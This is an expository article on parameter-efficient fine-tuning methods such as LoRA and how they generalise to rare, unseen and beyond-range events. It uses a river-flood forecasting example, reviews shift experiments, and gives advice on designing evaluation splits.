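# Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and rare, out-of-distribution events: what generalises and how to test it

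## Small updates to large models, and what counts as a rare event

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) techniques adapt a large pretrained neural network to a particular task by training a small share of its parameters, or a small added set, and freezing the rest. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the network's output for a given input. PEFT needs less memory and storage than retraining everything, which is the main reason it is popular. Whether the adapted network still works on data unlike the data used to adapt it is a separate question, which matters most when such data are scarce and errors do serious harm, as with a record flood.

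Developers first pretrain a network on a very large and varied collection of data, usually with an objective that needs no hand-written labels, such as predicting the next word of a text. The resulting network is called a foundation model. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe foundation models as general-purpose networks that others adapt to many tasks. Their definition of reliability includes accurate performance under distribution shift, which here means a difference between the tuning data and the data on which people later use the model. Later data that differ from the tuning data in this way are called out-of-distribution.

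Fine-tuning, the second stage, continues training on a much smaller dataset from the task at hand. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter from its pretrained value, so it produces a complete new copy of the network for each task. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, each copy has 175 billion parameters. Linear probing, at the opposite extreme, keeps the whole network frozen and trains only a new linear output layer. The probe can reweight the features that the network already computes but cannot create new ones. PEFT methods fall between these two extremes.

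### What the methods train

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the best known of them. Most of a network's parameters sit in large weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each pretrained matrix W₀ as it was and trained a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, then B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank, r, is the largest number of independent directions in which the correction can change the output. The person doing the tuning chooses r and the constant α, which scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

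Full fine-tuning trains mn parameters for an m by n matrix, while LoRA at rank r trains r(m + n). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 parameters. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives rank 8 as its example for matrices of about that width. LoRA's count grows in proportion to the rank and equals that of full fine-tuning at rank 2,048.

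Hu and colleagues based the design on the hypothesis that the change a network needs during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. The hypothesis does not hold everywhere. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on programming and mathematics and measured the change in its weights. The rank of that change was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA configuration. Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank, however, so the tasks may not have required one that high.

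Adapters came before LoRA. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new layers into a frozen network. Each adapter reduces its d inputs to m values, where m is smaller than d, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d values and adds the original inputs. Including biases, an adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, which is 69,640 at d = 4096 and m = 8, close to the LoRA figure above. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, adapters amounting to 3.6% of the network's parameters scored 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning.

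Learned prompts change a network's input and leave its weights fixed. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only a few vectors placed in front of the text, where ordinary words would go. A prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable parameters, compared with 11 billion parameters in the model.

Bias tuning trains only the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, which make up under 0.1% of the parameters in the models tested in *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021). On the GLUE development sets, the smaller version of BERT, a 2018 language model, averaged 82.3 with full fine-tuning and 82.4 with bias tuning. Training an equally small random sample of parameters instead gave an average of 78.5, and freezing the network gave 62.1. Both small updates therefore recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning,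 but the choice of parameters made a difference of about four points.

Selection methods calculate which existing parameters to update. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) gives each parameter a Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood for that parameter, which estimates how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in it. The highest-scoring parameters form the mask, and training can change only those. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to weather models and revises the mask during tuning.

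Surveys classify these methods slightly differently. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (2025) divides them into selective, additive, reparameterisation (which includes LoRA) and hybrid methods, while Cao and colleagues put prompt methods in a separate class. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues carefully tuned 14 PEFT methods on 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. Most had similar average accuracy but made different mistakes. Average accuracy over mostly ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to which method will fail on unusual ones.

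### Three things called rare

Papers use "rare" and "extreme" for at least three situations, and a model can succeed in one while failing in another. Suppose a hydrologist fine-tunes a pretrained weather model to forecast a river's level one day ahead, using twenty years of daily gauge readings, or about 7,300 days. The river rose above four metres on thirty of those days, across five floods, and the highest flood peaked at six metres.

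Only thirty of the 7,300 days in the tuning data, or 0.4%, are flood days. To test the model on such days, the hydrologist might set aside a random tenth of all days. Some flood days would then land in the test set while the days on either side of them stay in the tuning set. A crude forecaster that finds the most similar day in the tuning set and copies what followed would do well on these test days, because the most similar day usually comes from the same flood. Its good score would show that it had recorded those floods despite their scarcity, but not whether it could forecast a different flood.

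An unseen event is an event of a known kind and size whose data was not used in tuning. In this case, the hydrologist withholds every day of one flood that crested at five metres, so the copying forecaster has no neighbouring days to copy. If the other four floods came from spring snowmelt and this one from an autumn storm over dry ground, the nearest match may be a day when the river hardly rose, so a good forecast depends on what floods have in common.

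A beyond-range event is more extreme than anything in the tuning data, such as a crest of 7.5 metres. A second imaginary forecaster, perfect up to six metres but unable to output any higher figure, would forecast the withheld five-metre flood without error but underestimate this crest by 1.5 metres. Any method that copies or averages past outcomes has such a ceiling. A method without a ceiling can also fail, because a river that overtops its banks spreads across the plain, which changes the relation between rainfall and height that held at five metres.

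"Unseen" and "beyond-range" describe an event only in relation to the tuning data. The pretraining archive may include the flood that the hydrologist withheld, or larger floods on other rivers. A model that benefits from those examples has an easier task than one that must extrapolate without them.

Rarity and distribution shift overlap but are not the same. A model tuned on one river and then used on another faces a shift even on days without floods. If the frequency and character of floods don't change, the next flood is rare but comes from the same distribution. In classification, the tail, or rare end of a distribution, consists of the classes with the fewest examples. The idea of scarce cases applies directly there, but the idea of beyond-range events applies only where the classes have a natural order, such as severity.

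### Two opposed expectations

A small update may help with rare events. The pretraining data cover far more situations than any tuning set, so the pretrained network may already compute features useful in a flood, and full fine-tuning on 7,270 ordinary days and thirty flood days can overwrite them. Lester and colleagues argue that freezing a language model's core parameters stops tuning from altering its general understanding of language and reduces its capacity to memorise accidental cues in the tuning set. Cao and colleagues make a similar claim for weather models.

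There are two reasons to expect the opposite, that a small update hurts. The update may lack the capacity to represent what a flood requires, or pretraining may have contained nothing like the event, in which case freezing the pretrained weights preserves nothing useful. Ben-Zaken and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning gives a network new abilities ("learning") or brings out abilities it gained in pretraining ("exposing"). They favour exposing, partly because bias tuning performed so well. In their experiment on a question-answering dataset, though, bias tuning beat full fine-tuning on small subsets and lost to it on larger ones, which suggests that the larger subsets contained something to learn that biases alone could not capture.

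LoRA's algebra gives some support to both sides. At rank 8, the matrix A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to eight, so the correction adds nothing for inputs in the remaining 4,088 independent directions. Whatever it adds to the output also lies in eight directions. If the network represents a flood mostly by features outside A's eight directions, the layer keeps its pretrained response, and if the flood requires a change outside them, LoRA cannot make it in that layer. But a flood day also shares features with ordinary days, such as the season and the level upstream, and ordinary days mostly determine the eight directions. Fine-tuning can therefore change the layer's response to a flood even though W₀ stays fixed, because the layer computes with W₀ + (α/r)BA.

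Freezing the original weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA lost a substantial part of its performance on the original domain, and that a penalty on harmful changes recovered about four percentage points. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found settings of α and the learning rate at which LoRA caused more.

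Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what its parameters can hold. In Biderman and colleagues' programming experiments, LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% of test problems after training on 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of code, against 26.3% for full fine-tuning. On a far smaller set of programming questions and answers, the same rank matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%, while rank 16 reached about 36% after four passes through the data. Five floods are a very small dataset, and even at rank 1, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model trains about three million parameters, so it is unlikely to run out of capacity. A more plausible problem is that the flood days have to share the update's few directions with 7,270 ordinary days, and a training objective that averages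 over all days gives the flood days little weight.

Mai and colleagues show how experiments can distinguish these possibilities, though they used ordinary test images, not rare events. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the linear probe scored 78.1% and full fine-tuning only 62.4%. The pretrained features were already good, and retraining the whole model on 1,000 images damaged them. On photographs of house numbers, the probe scored 41.5% and full fine-tuning 88.9%, so there the features had to change. LoRA scored 85.7% on CIFAR-100 and 88.5% on the house numbers, so on these tasks, at least, a small update preserved useful features and could still adapt them where needed.

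In the river example, the results would support the preservation view if LoRA and full fine-tuning forecast ordinary days equally well, LoRA forecast the withheld five-metre flood better, and its advantage shrank as the rank increased. A reasonably good forecast of that flood from the linear probe would strengthen the case, since it would show that the frozen features contained useful information to preserve.

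If LoRA lacks capacity, it should fit the ordinary days but miss the floods in the tuning set, while full fine-tuning fits both, and the gap should close at higher rank. If LoRA reproduces the tuning floods closely and fails only on the withheld one, capacity is not the problem, and overfitting is a more likely explanation. If the knowledge is missing from pretraining, every method should do badly on the withheld flood, and the pretrained network should do no better there than an identical one trained from random starting values. These comparisons assume a learning rate tuned separately for each method. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a shared rate could accidentally produce the pattern expected from either low capacity or overfitting.

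Results on the 7.5-metre flood are harder to diagnose. The tuning set has no flood of that size on which to check the fit, and no data at that height to guide the extra parameters that full fine-tuning can change. An accurate prediction would have to come from pretraining, or from a relation learned on smaller floods that happens to hold at 7.5 metres. A method could therefore do best on the withheld five-metre flood because it preserved more of what the model learned in pretraining, and still do no better than the other methods at 7.5 metres.

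## Choosing a tuning method: the evidence on shifted data

Five floods are too few to rank a dozen tuning methods, so most of the evidence on small and large updates comes from ordinary distribution shift, where test cases are plentiful. For example, a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches, or one trained in clear weather is tested in fog. These experiments don't involve extremes, but they show when tuning damages an ability the model already had and when it fails to add one the new data require. Their results conflict, partly because researchers set up LoRA in different ways.

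### How a perfect fit can spoil an unfamiliar forecast

In 2022, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues gave an influential explanation of the damage in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A new task usually needs a new output layer, and full fine-tuning trains that layer and the pretrained features below it at the same time. When the features come from a single matrix applied to the input, gradient descent can change the matrix only along directions that occur in the tuning inputs. An input at right angles to all of those directions therefore produces the same features as before. But the output layer has adjusted to the changed features of the tuning inputs, so it no longer matches the unchanged features of the unfamiliar input.

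A small river model shows the effect. Suppose it has two input features, snowmelt x₁ and rain x₂, and one unit of either raises the river by two metres. The pretrained network adds them into a single measure of water, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. The forecast is vz, where v is the new output weight, which starts at 0 and should end at 2. Every flood in the tuning data comes from one unit of snowmelt and no rain.

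A linear probe trains only v, which reaches 2. The probe then also correctly forecasts a two-metre rise for one unit of rain, although its training data contained no rainstorms.

Full fine-tuning changes v and w₁ together but not w₂, because the gradient for w₂ contains the factor x₂, which is always zero in training. If the steps are very small, w₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when vw₁ = 2, and these two conditions give v ≈ 1.25 and w₁ ≈ 1.60. The network then forecasts snowmelt floods perfectly. For one unit of rain, it forecasts a rise of 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 metres, but the river actually rises by 2 metres.

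Training the output layer alone first avoids the problem. If v has already reached 2 when full fine-tuning begins, the error is zero and the other weights don't change. On ten shifted image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data but 7% less accurate on shifted data. Probing first and then fine-tuning everything was 1% more accurate than plain full fine-tuning on familiar data and 10% more accurate on shifted data.

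The argument holds only if the pretrained features are right for the unfamiliar case. If pretraining had left the rain weight at 0.5, the probe would forecast a one-metre rise and the fully fine-tuned model about 0.6 metres. Training on floods without rain could not improve either forecast.

### When LoRA leaves a prediction alone

For a layer with input x, LoRA adds (α/r)BAx to the pretrained output W₀x. If Ax = 0, the layer's output is exactly what it was before tuning, but an input unlike anything in the tuning data doesn't necessarily meet that condition. Training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. Gradient steps move B away from zero but change A only along the tuning inputs, so A keeps its random starting values in all other directions.

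Suppose the same feature layer has its output weight fixed at 1, and the correct snowmelt weight for the local river is 1.8. At rank 1, with α = 1, B is a single number b and A is a pair (a₁, a₂). If b starts at 0 and A at (0.6, 0.3), training on snowmelt has to bring the product ba₁ to 0.8. Small steps keep a₁² − b² at its starting value of 0.36, so training ends with a₁ = 1 and b = 0.8. The tuning floods involved no rain, so a₂ stays at 0.3, but the rain weight still rises from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24. If a₂ had started at −0.3, the rain weight would have fallen to 0.76. Full fine-tuning with the same fixed output weight would have left it at 1.

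LoRA can therefore disturb a response that full fine-tuning of the same layer preserves. The random contributions partly cancel at higher ranks. If there is one tuning direction and A stays close to its starting values, the unwanted change is typically about 1/√r as large as the wanted one, or roughly a third at rank 8.

This contrast is weaker in real networks. An inner layer's input is the output of earlier layers, which tuning may also have changed, and a storm day shares some features with a snowmelt day. Few inputs are at right angles to everything in the tuning set, so full fine-tuning also changes the network's responses to most unfamiliar inputs. Experiments are needed to show how much each method changes these responses and whether it makes them better or worse.

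### Image models that already cope with the shift

The largest advantage for small updates comes from an experiment by Mai and colleagues on CLIP, an image model pretrained to match pictures with text. They tuned it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100 images per class, and tested it on four shifted collections: newly gathered photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. LoRA scored 76.6% on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for full fine-tuning. On the shifted collections, LoRA averaged 55.9% and full fine-tuning 42.5%.

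All eight small-update methods in that test scored between 54.7% and 56.9% under shift, including bias tuning at 55.4%. Their scores were within about two points of each other, while each was at least twelve points from full fine-tuning.

The mismatch in the rainstorm example cannot fully explain this loss. Mai and colleagues took the output layer's starting weights from CLIP's own encoding of the class names, rather than using zeros or random values, so the layer suited the pretrained features from the beginning. Full fine-tuning still lost accuracy on the shifted images, presumably because it overwrote features needed to classify them.

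Weight averaging changed the ranking. The method, called WiSE, combines each pretrained matrix W₀ with its tuned version W₁:

W = (1 − c)W₀ + cW₁ = W₀ + c(W₁ − W₀)

Here c is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. For LoRA, averaging multiplies the correction BA by c. In the rank-1 example, c = 0.5 gives a snowmelt weight of 1.4 and a rain weight of 1.12, so the wanted and unwanted changes both shrink by half.

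In a deep network, accuracy need not shrink in the same proportion. Mai and colleagues found that averaging improved the small-update methods on both ordinary and shifted images, but it improved full fine-tuning more, enough to put it ahead on both. They suggest that averaging works because the tuned weights stay near the low-error region around the original weights, so weights in between also perform well. They leave open why full fine-tuning gains more.

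A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning without averaging can therefore overstate LoRA's advantage. But averaging requires an original network that can already do the task, as CLIP could through its class names. A weather model with a new, randomly initialised output layer for river levels has no useful original layer to average with. Averaging also requires choosing c, and picking the value that does best on the test images will make the result too optimistic.

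### Image models whose features have to change

Freezing the features hurt performance on unfamiliar styles in DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles that include photographs, paintings and quick drawings. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tuned a mid-sized vision model on one style at a time and tested it on the others. The linear probe averaged 61% on the unfamiliar styles and full fine-tuning 73%. LoRA, bias tuning and three other small-update methods came close to full fine-tuning.

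The style used for tuning mattered almost as much as the method. Models tuned on photographs, the style closest to the pretraining data, averaged 64% on the other styles, while those tuned on infographics averaged 73%. These averages use each model's highest score during training. A developer without labelled examples of the other styles would not know when to stop training and could end up with a lower score.

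In *LARGO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for full fine-tuning. They tuned a smaller vision model on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on four other styles. Full fine-tuning averaged 33.4% on those styles, LoRA 30.3% and the linear probe 19.8%. These percentages are far below those of Li and colleagues, who used a larger model, tuned it on several styles and reported peak scores, so only the rankings within each experiment are comparable. On ImageNet and the four shifted collections that Mai and colleagues used, Zhang and colleagues again found full fine-tuning ahead of LoRA, by 33.7% to 31.1%.

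Training a probe before full fine-tuning did not reliably improve accuracy on shifted data in these experiments. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 1.7 points on DomainNet. When a probe does badly, as it did here, starting full fine-tuning from the probe's output layer preserves features that were of limited use.

The results on street scenes fell in between. A model tuned on Cityscapes (street images in good weather) and tested on ACDC (fog, night, rain and snow) scored 70.1 with LoRA, 69.5 with full fine-tuning and 67.6 with a linear probe. The 0.6-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is a weak reason to prefer either. The probe's lower score suggests that the frozen features were good but incomplete.

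### A case where even LoRA changed too much

Detecting AI-generated images resembles the problem of unseen events, because new image generators keep appearing. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) used three recent vision models to train detectors on real images and images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the detectors on images from other generators and on Chameleon, a collection of images from the open internet.

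With a linear probe, Perception Encoder classified 95.9% of the Chameleon images correctly. LoRA reduced that to 71.9% at rank 4 and 63.5% at rank 8. The other two models also lost accuracy on Chameleon with LoRA. Across the 18 combinations of model, rank and test collection, LoRA beat the probe in only one, by half a percentage point. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, in which LoRA learned the marks that one generator leaves and overwrote broader information about what generated images look like.

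They also looked for the source of that knowledge by comparing two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture, one pretrained on web images and the other on satellite images. With a linear probe on each, the web version recognised 89.5% of the generated images in Chameleon and the satellite version 12.1%. This is consistent with the web version having benefited from exposure to generated images during pretraining, but doesn't prove it, because satellite and web images differ in many other ways. The web version had probably seen many similar images before tuning, so "unseen" in this experiment applies only to the tuning data.

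The same frozen features failed when the evidence was subtler. Zhou and colleagues tested real photographs that a generator had compressed and reconstructed without changing their content. The linear probes detected at most 17% of them, while a specialised detector trained on such reconstructions detected between 68% and nearly 100%, depending on the generator. Preserving features perfectly doesn't help detect a difference that they don't encode.

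The image results appear below. Blank cells mean that the experiment did not include the method or that the researchers gave no separate figure.

| Comparison | Linear probe | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues: CLIP, ImageNet to four shifted collections | | 55.9 | 42.5 |
| Li and colleagues: DomainNet, one style to the others | 61 | close to full | 73 |
| Zhang and colleagues: DomainNet, photographs to four styles | 19.8 | 30.3 | 33.4 |
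| Zhang and colleagues: ImageNet to four shifted collections | 8.9 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues: Perception Encoder, one generator to Chameleon | 95.9 | 63.5 (rank 8) | |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | 67.6 | 70.1 | 69.5 |

### Language models

*Look Within or Look Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case for full fine-tuning. The preprint covers 15 datasets and 11 adversarial test sets, whose inputs were altered or selected to make models fail. The conference version, *Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to 20 datasets. In both versions, parameter-efficient fine-tuning does well on standard tasks but falls behind full fine-tuning on complex and adversarial ones.

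Part of their argument is a proof that full fine-tuning can produce any network that a small update can, since it could make the same changes. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show which network training will find. In the rainstorm example, full fine-tuning could have set v to 2 and left w₁ at 1, but gradient descent found a different solution.

Liu and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between training error and expected error on new data. The bound is proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of trainable parameters and N is the number of examples. They conclude that each extra example helps full fine-tuning more, because p is larger. But a larger p also makes the bound for full fine-tuning higher at every N. By this formula, the small update is the better choice when examples are few, unless it cannot represent the solution.

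Their experiments fit this reading. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model on five classification tasks with between 5 and 200 examples per class. LoRA generally did better than full fine-tuning below 20 examples per class, matched it at 20, and did worse above that.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 22.9% of the problems with rank-8 LoRA and 30.0% with full fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 35.9% with LoRA and 47.0% with full fine-tuning. With 70 billion parameters, the scores were 61.0% and 62.0%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either score. These tests measure learning on the tuning task and don't deliberately shift the data.

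The adversarial tests come closer to shifted data. The smaller version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 90.0% with rank-8 LoRA and 88.7% with full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. On altered GLUE examples, full fine-tuning did better, scoring 36.6% to LoRA's 30.9%. More than half of that gap comes from one of the six tasks, a yes-or-no judgement of whether one sentence follows from another, on which LoRA scored 22.2% and full fine-tuning 41.8%. Both scores are below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced test, because the examples are designed to fool models. With the larger RoBERTa, the overall gap on altered examples was only 1.5 points.

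On reading comprehension, full fine-tuning led both before and after the questions were altered, but the alterations did not hurt LoRA more. The larger RoBERTa's F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 92.4 to 83.0 with full fine-tuning and from 90.8 to 81.4 with LoRA, a loss of 9.4 points in each case. The smaller model lost 10.7 points with full fine-tuning and 9.7 with LoRA.

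Adversarial tests may also be a poor guide to natural shifts. In the image experiments of Li and colleagues, resistance to deliberately altered photographs rose to about 25% in the first 400 training steps on one dataset, then fell to about 10% as tuning continued. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles in DomainNet levelled off and stayed roughly in line with ordinary accuracy. The second pattern is more relevant to natural events such as storms, which are not designed to fool a model.

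*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) is more favourable to LoRA, but it mainly measures error on text like the tuning text, and equal performance there doesn't establish equal performance under shift. On GLUE, for example, LoRA was slightly ahead on the original examples but behind on the altered ones. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA forgets less, but they were testing old skills, using general questions on common sense and basic science after tuning models on code or mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested altered versions of the new task, and a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

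### How far LoRA's settings explain the disagreements

Learning rate probably explains part of the ImageNet result in *LARGO*. Zhang and colleagues give a single learning rate, 0.00003, for those runs. LoRA works best at a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, so a shared rate that suits full fine-tuning would leave LoRA undertrained. The scores on ordinary ImageNet fit this explanation: 76.5% for full fine-tuning, 72.2% for LoRA and only 23.6% for the linear probe. The probe had most likely not finished training, because it scored so low on new photographs of the same kind as its training images.

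The DomainNet result is harder to dismiss because LoRA scored 72.6% on familiar photographs, one point below full fine-tuning, but trailed it by three points on the other styles. Poor training may contribute, but the gap on those styles was larger than LoRA's accuracy on photographs would suggest.

A well-tuned learning rate does not guarantee good results under shift, because developers normally choose the rate that gives the best accuracy on familiar data, and a higher rate can move the weights further from their pretrained values. Mai and colleagues tuned the rate, the weight decay and the size of each small update separately, so undertraining is unlikely to explain their results. The 13-point difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore more credible than if they had used a single shared setting.

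Rank has no consistent effect in these experiments. Increasing it from 4 to 8 lowered Perception Encoder's score on Chameleon by eight points and DINOv3's by nearly nine, but raised MetaCLIP 2's by more than six. In the reading-comprehension tests of Liu and colleagues, the smaller RoBERTa model had F1 scores of 77.3, 77.9 and 77.0 on altered questions at ranks 8, 16 and 32. A higher rank gives the update more capacity to learn the new task but also to overfit, and which effect matters more depends on the data.

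The number of trainable parameters is a poor measure of how much an update will disturb the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, LARGO, trains the same number of parameters as their LoRA baseline, to the nearest 10,000. It learns a limit on the size of each layer's update and starts A and B from the main directions of the pretrained matrix, whereas ordinary LoRA starts A from random values. LARGO scored 34.3% on the unfamiliar DomainNet styles, four points above LoRA and about one above full fine-tuning. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Still, the comparison suggests that an update's starting point and how large it can become matter as well as the number of parameters trained.

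Layer choice may account for some of LoRA's weaker results. Most modern networks alternate attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, with feed-forward layers, which process each part separately. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, even when both trained about 250 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention. Li and colleagues did too, but their LoRA stayed close to full fine-tuning under shift. Attention-only LoRA therefore does worse on some tasks, but it doesn't always fall behind full fine-tuning.

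The mathematics scores in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* remain unexplained. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, and by Thinking Machines' account, rank-8 LoRA should have ample capacity to learn them. But low-rank LoRA did lag on Biderman and colleagues' smaller programming dataset. A test on GSM8K with a separate learning rate for each method, LoRA on every layer and several ranks would show whether Liu and colleagues found a limit of small updates in general or only of the configuration they used.

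Settings cannot explain the whole pattern in the images. Based on the table's six rows, I think a better explanation would have to include what the pretrained model could already do with the shifted data.

 

CLIP's pretrained features already suited sketches and renditions before tuning on ImageNet, and every method that left most of those features unchanged kept much of CLIP's ability on such images. The vision models in the detection experiment had probably been pretrained on web data that included generated images, and even LoRA reduced their performance. On DomainNet, the linear probe was the weakest method in both experiments, and larger changes to the model helped. These experiments differ in model, data and training, so the pattern is a hypothesis that fits the results. A direct test would apply one tuning recipe to several pretrained models.

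### What this means for the choice

A linear probe is the starting point that takes the least compute. If a properly trained probe does about as well as LoRA on shifted validation data, or better, the pretrained features already contain most of what the task needs. The detection results then favour keeping the network frozen, or making an update small enough to check against the probe at every step. If the probe does much worse than LoRA, as it did on DomainNet, some of the features have to change. LoRA and full fine-tuning are then both reasonable choices, and neither is reliably better.

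The amount of tuning data can help decide between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found a crossover at about 20 examples per class, but they tested one model on five text tasks, so that number won't apply to rivers. Full fine-tuning will probably still need more examples, because it trains more parameters. For a hydrologist with five floods, LoRA is the better first choice, provided that it also fits the data from ordinary days.

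Full fine-tuning is worth reconsidering when memory allows it and the pretrained model can already do the task. In that case, LoRA should be compared with full fine-tuning plus weight averaging, because averaging reversed the order of the two methods in Mai and colleagues' experiment. Averaging should also be applied to LoRA, which only requires multiplying BA by c. The hydrologist can try several values of c without retraining, as long as the flood used for the final test isn't used to choose among them.

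A river forecast needs a new output layer, so the hydrologist should train that layer alone before changing the layers beneath it. This gives the linear probe's result without a separate training run and removes the mismatch that turned a two-metre rise into a forecast of 1.25 metres. The average of original and tuned weights can then start from the probe, which can already forecast, instead of from a network with a random output layer.

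A sensible first LoRA configuration adapts the feed-forward layers as well as attention, with a learning rate chosen separately from the one for full fine-tuning. Two or three ranks are worth trying, since we can't predict from the results above which will transfer best. If LoRA does much worse than full fine-tuning on ordinary days, its training needs to be checked before anyone draws conclusions from its flood forecasts.

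## Defining the event, splitting the data and choosing comparisons

The hydrologist now has a LoRA configuration and five floods to test it on. With so few events, the test design can change the result as much as the choice of method, so the hydrologist should settle the design before tuning.

### Fixing the event

A usable definition of a flood states the threshold, how long the river must stay above it, and when one flood ends and the next begins. Without that last rule, if the river dips to 3.9 metres for a day mid-flood, a four-metre threshold would split the flood in two, and one part could end up in the tuning set and the other in the test set. Counting peaks less than ten days apart as one flood would prevent this.

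The threshold should come from data that exclude the test period. Suppose the hydrologist tunes on the original twenty years, tests on the following five, and defines flood days as the highest 0.4% of days. In the tuning years, those are the thirty days above four metres. If the test years had another twenty days above four metres, the highest 0.4% of all 25 years would be only about 37 days, so the threshold would rise and about thirteen of the fifty days would no longer count as floods. The test data would then have changed the definition of a flood. A threshold with a physical meaning, such as the height of a levee, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either period.

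The definition should also name the record that counts as the truth. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies that compare AI forecasts with physics-based ones, and noted that conclusions about the intensity of tropical cyclones can reverse depending on the record used. Common choices are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and best-track data, the estimates that forecasting agencies make after each storm.

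Messori and colleagues also warn against testing only on events picked for their outcome, which rewards models that forecast extremes too often. A model that forecast a flood every day would get every flood day right, so the test set has to include ordinary days.

### Matching the split to the claim

Testing on a later period most closely matches how people will use the model, because they will tune it on past data and apply it to the future. It also captures changes over time, such as a warming climate or a new dam. But the later years may contain no flood, or only one much like those in the tuning set. If the data cover several rivers, all of them need the same cut-off date. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) warns of leakage through correlated series that overlap in time. For example, if the tuning data include a neighbouring river's readings from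 the test period, they contain information about the storms that raised the test river.

Withholding whole events tests whether a model can forecast an unseen event. Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026) did this with Californian wildfires in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*. The hydrologist can withhold each of the five floods in turn, so that all of them contribute to the result. However, this ignores chronological order, so a model tuned on a 2020 flood may be tested on one from 2008. That could hide a problem if the riverbed has changed since. If one storm floods two rivers, the hydrologist should withhold both floods together.

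Withholding whole regions tests whether the model works in a new place. If it fails on a new river, the cause could be the soil, the slope, the size of the river or the weather, and you can't tell which from the split alone. Success also doesn't show that the model can forecast events beyond the range of its training data. Messori and colleagues point out that weather without precedent in one location may have precedents elsewhere in that data.

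To test beyond-range events, the hydrologist can remove everything above a given intensity from the tuning data, for example every flood that peaked above 4.5 metres, including the days when it was still rising. This leaves less data, so the hydrologist should also tune a second model on data that keeps all the floods but omits the same number of ordinary days. If only the first model fails on large floods, the smaller dataset can't be the reason. A failure still applies only to the tested distance above the cutoff, because a model tuned on nothing above 4.5 metres might predict a crest of 4.7 metres accurately but fail at 6 metres.

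In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model, StormGen, to generate complete rainstorms over southeast Texas from the first hours of rain. They withheld from training all 96 storm windows beyond a boundary defined jointly by duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

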